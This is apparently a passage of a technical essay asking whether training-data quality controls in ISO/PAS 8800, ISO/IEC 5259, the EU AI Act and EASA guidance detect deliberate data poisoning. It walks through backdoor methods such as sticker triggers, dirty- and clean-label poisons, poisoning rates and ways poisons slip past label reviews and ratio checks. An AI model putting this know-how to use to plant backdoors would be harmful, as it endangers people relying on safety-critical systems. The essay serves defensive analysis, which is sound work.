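# Whether data-quality controls built for accidental defects catch deliberately poisoned training data

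## Accidental defects and deliberate poisoning in training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to make a machine-learning model trained on it behave as an attacker wants. Data-quality controls are the checks and cleaning steps that engineers use to find accidental defects, such as wrong labels, gaps, duplicates or bias. When a model does safety-related work, such as reading road signs for a car, the results of these controls can serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety standards require training data to be complete, accurate and representative, but their drafters wrote those requirements mainly with accidents in mind. Whether the same controls also stop deliberate poisoning depends a good deal on the kind of poisoning.

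### How a classifier learns, and what goes wrong by accident

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers collect a training set of n pairs (x, y), where x is the image and y the label, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average loss as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

The loss L is large when the model gives a low probability to the assigned label. The program adjusts the parameters in small steps. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) points out that, with the usual loss functions, the examples the model currently gets wrong affect these adjustments most. The procedure does not distinguish true labels from false ones, so if a picture of a stop sign is labelled "speed limit", training pushes the model towards classifying that picture as a speed limit sign. After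 training, the developers measure accuracy on images they held back.

Real datasets contain many accidental errors. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, examined ImageNet-1k, a long-standing benchmark of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its builders gathered pictures from the web with automated tools and then asked crowd workers only to confirm that the named object was present. Kisel and colleagues estimate that nearly a quarter of the training images in the class "tiger cat" show tigers. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes for what is now the same machine. Some photographs are in both the training and the validation set, which makes models look better than they are. The right labels are also hard to determine. Several earlier studies had re-checked about 57% of the validation images, but all of a picture's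 reviewers agreed on the label for only 33% of the whole validation set.

In specialised fields the rates can be much higher. *CleanPatrick* (2025) reports that medical crowd workers who re-examined Fitzpatrick17k, a set of photographs of skin conditions, found label errors in 32% of the images and near duplicates in 21%. Another 4% were off-topic, for instance because they were so blurred that the skin condition hardly showed. Such images are outliers, samples that lie far from the rest of the data.

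Driving datasets have a different mix of defects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four well-known image sets, with at least eleven people judging the class of each object. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, they counted 22,710 objects that the original annotators had not marked, equal to 57.4% of the original annotations, though some of these objects lay in regions the original annotators had set aside as "don't care". Wrong classes came to 2.6% in KITTI and only 0.1% in Cityscapes, another street dataset. By that standard, a road-sign dataset with one wrong label in a thousand would be rather good.

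A dataset can also be defective as a whole even when every image in it is correct. Completeness and representativeness are judged against the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as weather, light and road type. A dataset is complete if it has enough samples from every part of that domain, and representative if its distribution matches that of the conditions of use. ImageNet's 50 validation images of planetaria are all labelled correctly, but 34 of them show the same building in Buenos Aires, so they are not representative of the world's planetaria.

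### Kinds of poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. It does not cover failures that arise without an adversary.

The common names for poisoning attacks can be confusing because some describe the attacker's method and others the goal. Label flipping is a method in which the attacker changes only the labels and leaves the inputs as they were. It can serve several goals, including an availability attack, which lowers the model's accuracy across the board so that nobody can rely on it. Vassilev and colleagues say that developers can usually detect availability attacks by monitoring ordinary performance measures, because the damage is large, and that label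 flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to cause such damage.

A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs, perhaps a single photograph, without affecting its general performance. An attacker who controls labels can do this by inserting several samples with the desired wrong label. Most research on targeted attacks therefore studies the harder case, in which the attacker can't control the labels.

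A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker on a sign or, for a language model, a rare phrase. The attacker has to act twice, first by altering the training data and later by putting the trigger in the input when the model is used.

Backdoor poisons are either dirty-label, with a label that is visibly wrong for the content, or clean-label, with a label that a human reviewer would accept. A stop sign with a sticker, labelled as a speed limit, is a dirty-label poison. If the training set contains many plain stop signs labelled "stop" and a few stickered ones labelled "speed limit", the model learns to associate the sticker with "speed limit" because the sticker is the feature that tells the two groups apart. If the stickered sign is instead a correctly labelled speed-limit sign, the model can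 classify it by its shape and digits, and the sticker does little to improve its predictions.

Researchers describe an attack's size and effect with a few quantities, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for them. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the total number of training samples, ρ = |I_p| / N. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without a trigger, that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered (or otherwise targeted) test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

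Definitions of the attack success rate differ in whether they count test images that already belong to the attacker's target class. Turner and colleagues leave these images out, while the formula of Abbasi and colleagues includes them. On a balanced test set with ten classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would score close to zero under the first definition and about 10% under the second. This difference matters for weak attacks but hardly affects success rates above 90%.

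### The BadNets traffic signs

In the first well-known backdoor experiment, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 images of US road signs in three broad classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They first trained a standard object-detection network on these images as a baseline. They then made poisoned versions of the training set by pasting a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of the stop signs and changing the label of those copies to "speed limit". They tried a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as triggers, and did not change the network's architecture.

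| Trigger | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest baseline) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The poisoned network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

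They concluded that the poisoned networks would pass validation because average clean accuracy stayed close to the baseline. The averages support that conclusion, but clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 to 12 points, and a careful tester might have asked why. However, the customer in their scenario has only a target accuracy to check against, with no honestly trained version of the network for comparison, and a drop on one class would not by itself reveal that the attack used a sticker.

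The damage also survived some retraining. Gu and colleagues adapted a poisoned network for US traffic signs to Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish images. The adapted network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network adapted from the unpoisoned baseline scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

Attackers have developed new methods since BadNets. Abbasi and colleagues describe triggers that look like natural reflections, triggers that warp the image imperceptibly, and triggers that a generator computes separately for each image. They also note that physical triggers such as stickers, though often highly effective, are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality, so one successful photograph near an office is weak evidence of how often a sticker would work on the road.

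### Which attacker

Data-quality controls could not be expected to stop the attacker in BadNets. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who outsources the whole training job to a party that can change anything, including the training settings or the finished parameters. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they sometimes had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work.

The relevant attacker can place data in the training set before training but does not control the training code. In NIST's terms, the attacker has training data control and, for a backdoor, testing data control, but not source code control or model control. Control over labels varies. Vassilev and colleagues use "label limit" for the case where the attacker cannot set the labels of the poisoned samples, which is realistic when someone else does the labelling. The attacker might be an insider on a data-collection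 team or an outsider whose images a developer gathers from a public source. Provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it, bears directly on whether such an attacker can get data into the training set at all.

An attacker who can only add samples, and who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data, can still plant a backdoor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, using about 600,000 face images of 1,283 people. They pasted a pair of purple sunglasses onto faces as the trigger and labelled those images as the person they wanted to impersonate. Adding 57 such images, roughly 0.01% of the data, gave an attack success rate above 90%. These were dirty-label poisons on a face-recognition task, so the number does not carry over to road signs, but the result shows that a backdoor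 need not take up a noticeable share of the data.

### One dataset with 100 bad images

Suppose a developer has 100,000 images of traffic signs, each showing one sign. This size is realistic because the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, which *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) describes, has 100,000 street images from around the world and 300 classes of sign. Suppose also that 100 of the developer's images, or 0.1%, are bad in one of the following ways.

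- **Version A:** 100 images, picked at random, have random wrong labels. Nobody intended this.
- **Version B:** 100 images of stop signs carry a small yellow sticker, and an attacker has labelled them "speed limit". These are dirty-label poisons.
- **Version C:** 100 images of speed-limit signs carry the same sticker and have the correct label, "speed limit". These are clean-label poisons.

In both B and C, the attacker hopes the trained model will classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. All the versions contain the same number of bad images, so counting bad images alone cannot distinguish them.

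Version A probably has very little effect on the model. Turner and colleagues observe that bad samples tend to degrade a model only slightly in a benign setting, and the errors here are scattered over many classes and do not reinforce each other. In version B, all 100 errors push the model in the same direction, and each contains the same visual cue. Chen and colleagues' attack worked with 57 images in a much larger set, so version B should be treated as a working attack.

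Version C needs a qualification, because a plain sticker on correctly labelled images mostly fails, for the reason given above. When Turner and colleagues tried it, the attack passed 50% success for only one class, even with a quarter of the target class poisoned. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, got better results on German traffic signs by laying a faint wave pattern over the whole image. They added the pattern to 20% of the training images of one class and left the labels alone. The trained network classified clean signs with over 95% accuracy in every class but classified many signs as the target class when the pattern was present, though often only when they made it stronger at test time. With about 1,000 images per class and 16,000 in all, they poisoned about 200 images, or 1.25% of the training set, which is more than ten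 times the rate in version C.

Later attacks needed fewer poisoned images. Turner and colleagues altered the poisoned images slightly to make their natural features harder to learn from, which left the model more dependent on the trigger. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label backdoor that works with 0.05% of the training set, half the rate in version C. Version C therefore needs some similar alteration to its images, in addition to the sticker, to be a serious threat at 0.1%, and its labels would still be correct.

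In a simple label check, a reviewer looks at each image and confirms or rejects its label, much as the crowd workers did for ImageNet. The check should catch the errors in versions A and B equally well in every image the reviewer sees. It passes all 100 images in version C, correctly, because the sign in the picture really is a speed-limit sign. Adding reviewers would not help. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) reports that at least two annotators saw each sign, which is a sensible guard against slips but does not protect against poison whose label is true.

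Accidental errors can be highly systematic, as the tigers among the tiger cats show, so being systematic does not distinguish poison from accidental error. Kisel and colleagues trace many of these errors to the way the dataset was built. A more important difference is that accidental defects do not change in response to the check, so a better method for finding wrong labels will find more of the mislabelled tigers. An attacker who knows or guesses the method can choose samples that pass it. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack.

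The move from dirty to clean labels is an example of this. Turner and colleagues first showed that a crude filter exposes BadNets-style poisons. They hid 100 of them among 50,000 images and trained a standard classifier on 1,024 trusted examples. They then ranked all the images by how poorly their labels matched the classifier's predictions and inspected the worst 300. These included about 20 of the 100 poisons, which were plainly mislabelled. Turner and colleagues then designed poisons with correct labels, which removed the mismatch the filter relied on. A detection rate measured on accidental errors is therefore good evidence about future accidental errors from the same source, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who can see the same result and plan around it.

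Even a label check that never catches a clean-label poison may force an attacker to place more poisoned images or put more work into each one. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label ones, and Barni and colleagues say that leaving the labels unchanged requires corrupting a larger fraction of the images.

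## What ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 5259 and the EU AI Act ask of training data

The standards and laws behind data-quality controls show which defects their drafters had in mind. ISO/PAS 8800 is the main document for road vehicles. ISO/IEC 5259 covers data quality for machine learning in any industry, and the EU AI Act makes some similar requirements law.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and its clause on data

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in the safety-related electronics of series-production vehicles. It extends ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but handle some situations badly. ISO describes the standard's subject as unsafe behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors". That list does not include attacks,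 although one could call a backdoor an output insufficiency.

The full text of ISO/PAS 8800 costs 227 Swiss francs. The free preview includes the introduction and table of contents, but only the headings of clause 11, which covers data. Two public documents cover much of the rest. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, restates the clause's requirements and applies them to a road-sign detector. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker Qualcomm, turns them into measurable requirements. ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, so the text may change, but the catalogue lists two preliminary projects for a successor as abandoned.

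**Safety analysis.** Clause 11 gives more pages to this step than to any other. Developers look for insufficiencies in the dataset, trace their root causes and work out whether they could lead to a breach of a safety requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues describe four methods:

- In a hazard and operability study, engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data, which can expose a lack of pedestrians at night.
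- Fault tree analysis works backwards from a hazard to its possible causes.
- Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from a possible failure, such as a labelling error.
- System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe interactions across the whole system, including the training process.

All four could cover poisoning. An engineer could write "someone relabels stickered stop signs" into a fault tree as a cause of a missed stop sign. But somebody has to think of it, and the examples in Abbaspour et al. are ordinary ones: missing pedestrians, labelling errors, omitted scenarios and shifts in the data.

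Hawkins writes five example requirements for the road-sign detector. The images must be representative of what the vehicle's camera will see, and they must show only signs found on UK roads. The box that annotators draw around a sign must contain the whole sign. Each type of sign must have the same number of samples. The data must also include samples for every viable combination of four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which gives up to 1,728 combinations.

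Version C, the 100 speed-limit signs with a sticker and a correct label, can meet all of these requirements. It would help meet the last one, because the listed conditions include 10% obscuration and minor damage, and a sticker is a fair example of either. Version B, the stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit", also does surprisingly well, because Hawkins's only example of an accuracy requirement concerns the box around the sign and not its class. However, a reviewer checking boxes would presumably notice that a stop sign was mislabelled.

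**Design and implementation.** Developers next choose their sources, decide how to divide the data, and collect, clean and label it. In Hawkins, the developers start with about 52,000 images of German roads in 43 classes. They remove signs that the UK doesn't use, merge some rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. Hawkins attributes labelling mistakes to human error and notes that they become more likely as the team grows.

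Discarding surplus images would remove some poison by chance. If the developers kept a random half of the speed-limit images, they would discard about 50 of the 100 poisoned images in version C, but the poisoned share of that class would stay about the same.

The way the data is split could help the attacker. Hawkins's developers set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. In version B, a random split made after the poisoning would put about 20 stickered stop signs in the test set, still labelled "speed limit". A backdoored model would also classify them as "speed limit", and the test would count those answers as correct. Hawkins also has a separate team create the final verification data, which avoids this problem, but those images would expose the backdoor only if some of them showed the trigger.

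**Verification and validation.** Verification compares the dataset with its written requirements, and validation asks whether it suits the intended use. One of Abbaspour and colleagues' example requirements is that a dataset have at least 10,000 images, all annotated:

Pass ⇔ (images ≥ 10,000) and (annotated images = images)

A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails, which shows that 1,500 images missed the annotation step. All three versions of the running example's 100,000 images pass. Another requirement caps pedestrian occlusion at 70%, so samples at 69.9% and 70.0% pass and one at 70.1% fails. Precise limits make a check repeatable, but an attacker who knows them also knows exactly what the poisoned data must meet.

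In Hawkins's account, developers check the labelling by training the annotators and reviewing random samples of their work. This can catch version B if a sample includes a poisoned image. For validation, Abbaspour and colleagues include error guessing, in which engineers use their experience to invent difficult tests. Their example is a shadow that the model mistakes for an obstacle. An engineer who had read about BadNets might try a stop sign with a sticker, but there are very many possible triggers.

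**Maintenance.** After release, developers watch for changes in the environment and refresh the data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which images the deployed system got wrong go back to the annotators and then into the next training run. This process repairs accidental gaps, but each round also brings in data that an attacker may have influenced.

### The nine dataset properties

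Abbaspour and colleagues take nine safety properties from ISO/PAS 8800 and state what evidence they would accept for each. The last column shows the results of applying these definitions to the running example.

| Property | Accepted evidence | Typical accidental defect | Would it expose version B or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Annotation rules, quality checks or a measured label-error rate | Wrong labels | B, in the images reviewed |
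| Completeness | Coverage targets or checks for missing metadata | No night-time images | Neither |
| Correctness | Evidence that the data match the real thing they should show | Faulty sensor data | Neither, if the stickers were real |
| Independence | Rules for splitting the data and checks for overlap | The same street in training and test data | Neither |
| Integrity | Controls against corruption and processing errors | Damaged files | Only changes made after a trusted copy exists |
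| Representativeness | Comparison of the data's distribution with the ODD | Too many sunny days | Unlikely at 0.1% |
| Temporality | Attention to ageing, drift and updates | Outdated signs | Neither |
| Traceability | Records that allow others to reconstruct how the data was used | Lost dataset versions | Neither directly, but it helps an investigation |
| Verifiability | Objective procedures and machine-checkable evidence | Claims that nobody can check | Neither |

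"Integrity" is the property most likely to mislead, because in security work the word usually implies protection against tampering. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security*, a report from the European telecoms standards body ETSI, devotes a chapter to data integrity in that sense. Abbaspour and colleagues instead define it as controls against "data corruption or processing errors". They find explicit evidence of integrity for the large driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open, based on features such as calibrated sensors, orderly packaging and public evaluation tools. These are good signs of careful engineering, but they have little bearing on whether anyone added poisoned images.

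The ratings also measure documentation more than content. KITTI gets only partial credit for accuracy because its makers published no quantified label audit. Partial credit seems right, given how many unlabeled objects Penquitt and colleagues later found in it.

### Where attackers come in

No heading in the table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 mentions security, attacks or poisoning, and neither does any heading in the August 2024 draft, which lists the annexes in more detail. The introduction's table of related publications includes ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and three others, but not ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The free preview doesn't show whether the body of clause 11 refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434 for malicious causes.

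Two requirements that Hawkins restates are broad enough to cover poisoning anyway. The safety analysis must identify the "root causes" of dataset insufficiencies, and these are not limited to accidental causes. Clause 12, on testing the finished system, requires evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties", which by any reasonable reading includes the absence of backdoors. However, the suggested methods derive test cases from the requirements, classes of similar inputs, boundary values and error guessing, and only error guessing would be likely to produce a test containing a backdoor's trigger.

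The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 also requires companies to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity staff. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) reports that the draft of ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving, had an annex called "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", and ISO describes that annex as an application of ISO/PAS 8800.

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), contains requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in vehicle electronics, including their components and interfaces, but prescribes no particular technology. The security team has to decide to extend its analysis back to the training data, because labelled images on a contractor's server are not vehicle electronics, even though the model trained on them will be part of some. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) lists two forthcoming follow-up documents, one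 on assurance levels and attack feasibility and the other on verification and validation.

Security guidance can also recommend data-quality controls. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) names data poisoning as a threat and lists data validation and sanitization first among the mitigations, ahead of adversarial training, version control and integrity checks. If "data validation" means the checks in clause 11, the security team is relying on controls that the data team designed to catch accidental defects.

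### ISO/IEC 5259 and its measures

ISO/IEC 5259, *Data quality for analytics and machine learning*, is a series of standards from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Part 1 gives an overview and defines terms, Part 2 covers data-quality measures, Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, Part 4 provides a process framework and Part 5 provides a governance framework.

Part 2 of ISO/IEC 5259 takes characteristics such as accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness from ISO/IEC 25012, an older general model of data quality. It adds others that matter for machine learning, including balance, diversity, relevance, representativeness and similarity. Credibility comes closest to addressing deliberate poisoning, because ISO/IEC 25012 includes in it the truthfulness of the data's stated origin.

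Many of the measures are ratios. Here are three simple ones of this kind, for accuracy, completeness and balance:

- Label accuracy = correctly labelled images / all images
- Label completeness = images with a label / all images
- Balance of two classes = images labelled "stop" / images labelled "speed limit"

Suppose the developer's 100,000 images include 1,000 stop signs and 5,000 speed-limit signs, all the original labels are correct, and the attacker alters existing images instead of adding new ones.

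| | Label accuracy | Label completeness | Stop / speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dataset | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| Version A (random errors) | 0.999 | 1.000 | about 0.200 |
| Version B (dirty-label) | 0.999 | 1.000 | 900 / 5,100 = 0.176 |
| Version C (clean-label) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.200 |

Version C has the same values as the clean dataset. If the attacker added the 100 images instead, the balance would fall to 1,000 / 5,100 = 0.196. But a developer has no clean copy to compare it with, and a difference that small would be unlikely to raise concern.

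Version B changes two of the measures, but its label accuracy is the same as that of the nearly harmless version A, and both would meet a target of 99% or even 99.9%. The balance shifts further, but sign counts vary a lot between regions and collection routes, so the shift has many possible innocent explanations. A ratio over the whole dataset counts the errors without recording that all 100 share a sticker and a wrong class. Someone would have to examine the errors together to see that pattern. Part 2's measures don't prevent this, but calculating these ratios doesn't involve it.

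Poisoning can even improve measures of coverage. If a developer counts how many of the required weather and lighting conditions appear in the data, an attacker can raise that count by supplying correctly labelled examples of signs in rare fog.

### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with data quality and data poisoning in separate articles, both applying to high-risk systems. Article 10, on data governance, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Providers must also attend to the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, and to possible biases and gaps. The article does not mention poisoning, though attention to the data's origin helps against it.

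Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies in one paragraph and attacks in another. The paragraph on attacks requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning). Model poisoning would matter for Hawkins's detector because its training starts from the parameters of an earlier system for an autonomous truck, and Gu and colleagues found that some of the damage from a backdoor survived retraining.

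A dataset like version C could satisfy all of Article 10's quality requirements, so any duty to look for the poison would have to come from Article 15. Version B contains errors, but a rate of 0.1% arguably still meets Article 10's standard of "the best extent possible". Article 15's general duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties", a term that doesn't fit an employed annotator well, but its sentence on data poisoning has no such limit.

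Both articles apply directly to a system that screens job applicants, for example, but not to a car that reads road signs. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval law and requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adds AI rules to that law.

The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for such high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

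European standards bodies are writing the technical detail. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The draft European standard for cybersecurity is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. Its scope repeats Article 15's list of attacks almost word for word, including data poisoning and the qualification "where appropriate".

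The draft on datasets, for Article 10, mentions poisoning. Davenport, convenor of the working group responsible, outlines the version of 25 June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. That version has a heading for "poisoned data" in the chapter on raw data and another for "poisoned annotations" in the chapter on labelling, and both refer the reader to cybersecurity. This division fits the attacks well because label flipping belongs under annotations, version C under raw data and version B under both. People who prepare the data can also learn of the problem from these headings, which they cannot do from the published headings of ISO/PAS 8800.

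### Whether the split makes sense

Safety and security engineers have good reasons to work from separate documents. Attackers, unlike accidental defects, adapt to checks. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) add in *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* that a manufacturer has limited time to find weaknesses before a vehicle goes on sale, while attackers can look for them throughout its life and need to succeed only once.

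The tools differ as well. ETSI's report has sections on supply-chain security and cryptographic mechanisms next to its section on analysing datasets and models. A cryptographic signature can show that a file has not changed since someone signed it, whether or not the label is right, so it protects against both clean-label and dirty-label tampering after signing. Carmakers cannot ignore security because, as Wooderson and colleagues point out, UN Regulation 155 makes it part of vehicle approval in markets including the EU, Japan and South Korea.

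The main argument against the split is that readers of one document may assume it also covers the other problem. *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, from the trade publication Automotive IQ, says that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses cybersecurity and emphasises robust measures against malicious attacks. The published scope of ISO/PAS 8800 does not support this. Careful specialists can leave gaps too. Abbaspour and colleagues provide properties, tests and pass criteria for safe datasets, but leave protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorised changes to future research. Wooderson and colleagues list training-data poisoning as a possible attack on object detection and battery management. For traffic-sign recognition, which BadNets attacked by poisoning training data, they list only adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a finished model.

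*AI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the two disciplines as not well integrated, despite long recognition that security failures can cause safety failures.

An attacker could exploit this with version C. Suppose that an outside supplier photographs the stickered speed-limit signs and delivers the photos with correct labels. The security team confirms that the files came from the supplier and that nobody has altered them since. The data team confirms that the labels are right. Both teams have followed their procedures, but the poison is still in the dataset. The case against separate documents is therefore strongest for poison that was present when the data arrived. A cross-reference like the one in the European draft would at least make it clear that somebody has to look for such poison, but that person would still need a method that works on correctly labelled images.

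## What European aviation guidance asks of training data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* in March 2024 to show companies what evidence it expects for machine learning in aircraft, air traffic control and other parts of aviation. It is the nearest aviation equivalent to ISO/PAS 8800, but it is free, so anyone can check the exact wording. It also points from data quality to security, which the published headings of ISO/PAS 8800 do not.

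Issue 02 is non-binding guidance. It sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval, and suggests ways to meet many of them, called "anticipated means of compliance". It covers systems that assist a person and those that act under a person's full oversight. For supervised learning, EASA will at first accept only applications outside the most critical assurance levels, which limits how much harm an undetected backdoor could do.

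### Learning assurance

Engineers usually justify trust in aircraft software by tracing each part of the code to a written requirement. This method does not work for the parameters of a trained model, because nobody writes them. EASA extends it with learning assurance, which it defines as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The finished component must also perform at the specified level, generalise to new data and be robust.

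*CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and the company Daedalean, lists the steps of a W-shaped process, from data management through model training and implementation to verification of the model in its final form. One step is an independent verification of the data and the learning.

The word "errors" doesn't fit poisoning well. A program trained on version B of the running example, where stickered stop signs are labelled "speed limit", learns a pattern that predicts the labels, which is what training is supposed to produce. The resulting backdoor could still count as a failure of robustness, because EASA defines robustness as maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions and includes adversarial cases. But the applicant would have to foresee a stop sign with that sticker.

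Applicants must confirm that the system cannot keep learning in service, so an attacker cannot change a deployed model just by showing it misleading images. Such images could still affect a later model if the developers recorded them and used them for retraining.

### Requirements for the data

Objective DA-03 tells applicants to describe the ODD with measurable parameters, such as brightness or blur, and to give a range for each. EASA then distinguishes several kinds of troublesome data by their relation to those ranges:

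- An **outlier** is outside the range of at least one parameter.
- An **inlier** is a value that wrongly falls inside the ranges because of an error in data management.
- A **novelty** is inside the ranges only because the description lacks a parameter that would have excluded it.

This definition of an outlier is narrower than the usual one, which is a sample far from the rest of the data. A sign with a sticker on it, photographed in ordinary light and weather, is inside every range, so it is not an outlier under this definition, regardless of its label.

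The sticker could be a novelty. EASA says that novelties generally come from a poor description of the domain and that applicants may extend the domain after analysis. The engineers would have to notice the stickers before they could do this analysis and add "sticker on the sign" as a parameter. A count by class would then show that nearly all the stickered signs had the label "speed limit", which would expose both version B and version C, the correctly labelled speed-limit signs.

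Objective DA-04 requires applicants to document their data quality requirements for relevance, format, accuracy, resolution and annotation. They must be able to determine where the data came from and trace it through the whole pipeline. They also need mechanisms against corruption in storage, processing and transmission, and requirements for completeness, representativeness and the independence of the training, validation and test sets.

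A note under DA-04 lets applicants who use outside data, such as an open dataset or a contractor's delivery, treat a later stage of the pipeline as the "origin" and explain how the source was managed up to that point. This is practical, since few companies can trace a public image back to the camera. But an outside attacker would tamper with the data before that stage, where the applicant only has to explain how the source was managed.

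### Cleaning and verification

Objective DM-04 covers cleaning. The suggested steps include harmonising units, filling in missing values, correcting spelling mistakes, cropping images and managing outliers. EASA lets applicants keep outliers, cap them or sometimes remove them, depending on the effect on the data quality requirements. None of these steps would single out version B or C, although coarse merging of pixels might blur a very small trigger.

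Objective DM-07 requires verification throughout data management, and its suggested means of compliance cover five qualities.

One method of checking completeness divides the range of operating conditions into boxes and counts the samples in each. Ten bands of distance to the runway, five times of day and four kinds of weather give 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 boxes. An empty box means the data has no samples for that combination of conditions. A poisoned image adds one to its box's count, just as a clean image does.

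Another method, principal component analysis, projects the data onto a plane, where engineers look for clusters and empty spaces. EASA treats a dense cluster as a sign of imbalance. Poisoned images might form such a cluster if the trigger dominated the projection, but 100 small stickers among 100,000 varied photographs are unlikely to dominate it.

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find out how well such methods work. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and used more than 80 references to choose methods to test. They tried the methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones they knew well, and finally on aviation tasks, including spotting dents and lightning damage on aircraft, transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, and collision avoidance for drones.

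None of the methods isolated even a subset of the factors, although ideally a method would isolate each one. The information they gave remained "fuzzy" and needed rigorous expert analysis. The experiments on speech data gave no helpful results. Galibert and colleagues still call the results encouraging overall, because they dismissed few methods and found the rest useful for structuring an assessment. They recommend combining methods because none was enough alone.

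These experiments used data that no one had deliberately poisoned. If experts struggle to say how complete such a dataset is, a completeness assessment is a poor way to detect tampering with one image in a thousand.

To check that a dataset is representative, EASA suggests standard statistical tests that compare distributions of simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. It warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can codify every possible background. An alternative is a "distribution discriminator", a function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. A discriminator that scores the dataset as a whole is unlikely to flag a poisoned dataset in which 99.9% of the images are untouched.

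EASA lists six sources of error and bias under accuracy and correctness, and all six are accidental. The last column shows how poisoned data could enter by the same path.

| Source of error | EASA's example or comment | Poison on the same path |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the sourced data | Residual errors or missing data in a database | Poisoned images in a supplier's or public dataset |
| Sensors | Different cameras in development and operation | None likely |
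| Collection from a single source | – | Images from a dishonest supplier |
| Sampling | – | A biased selection by an insider |
| Cleaning | Removal of presupposed outliers | Changes by an insider during cleaning |
| Annotation | Mistakes by a manual annotation team | Version B |

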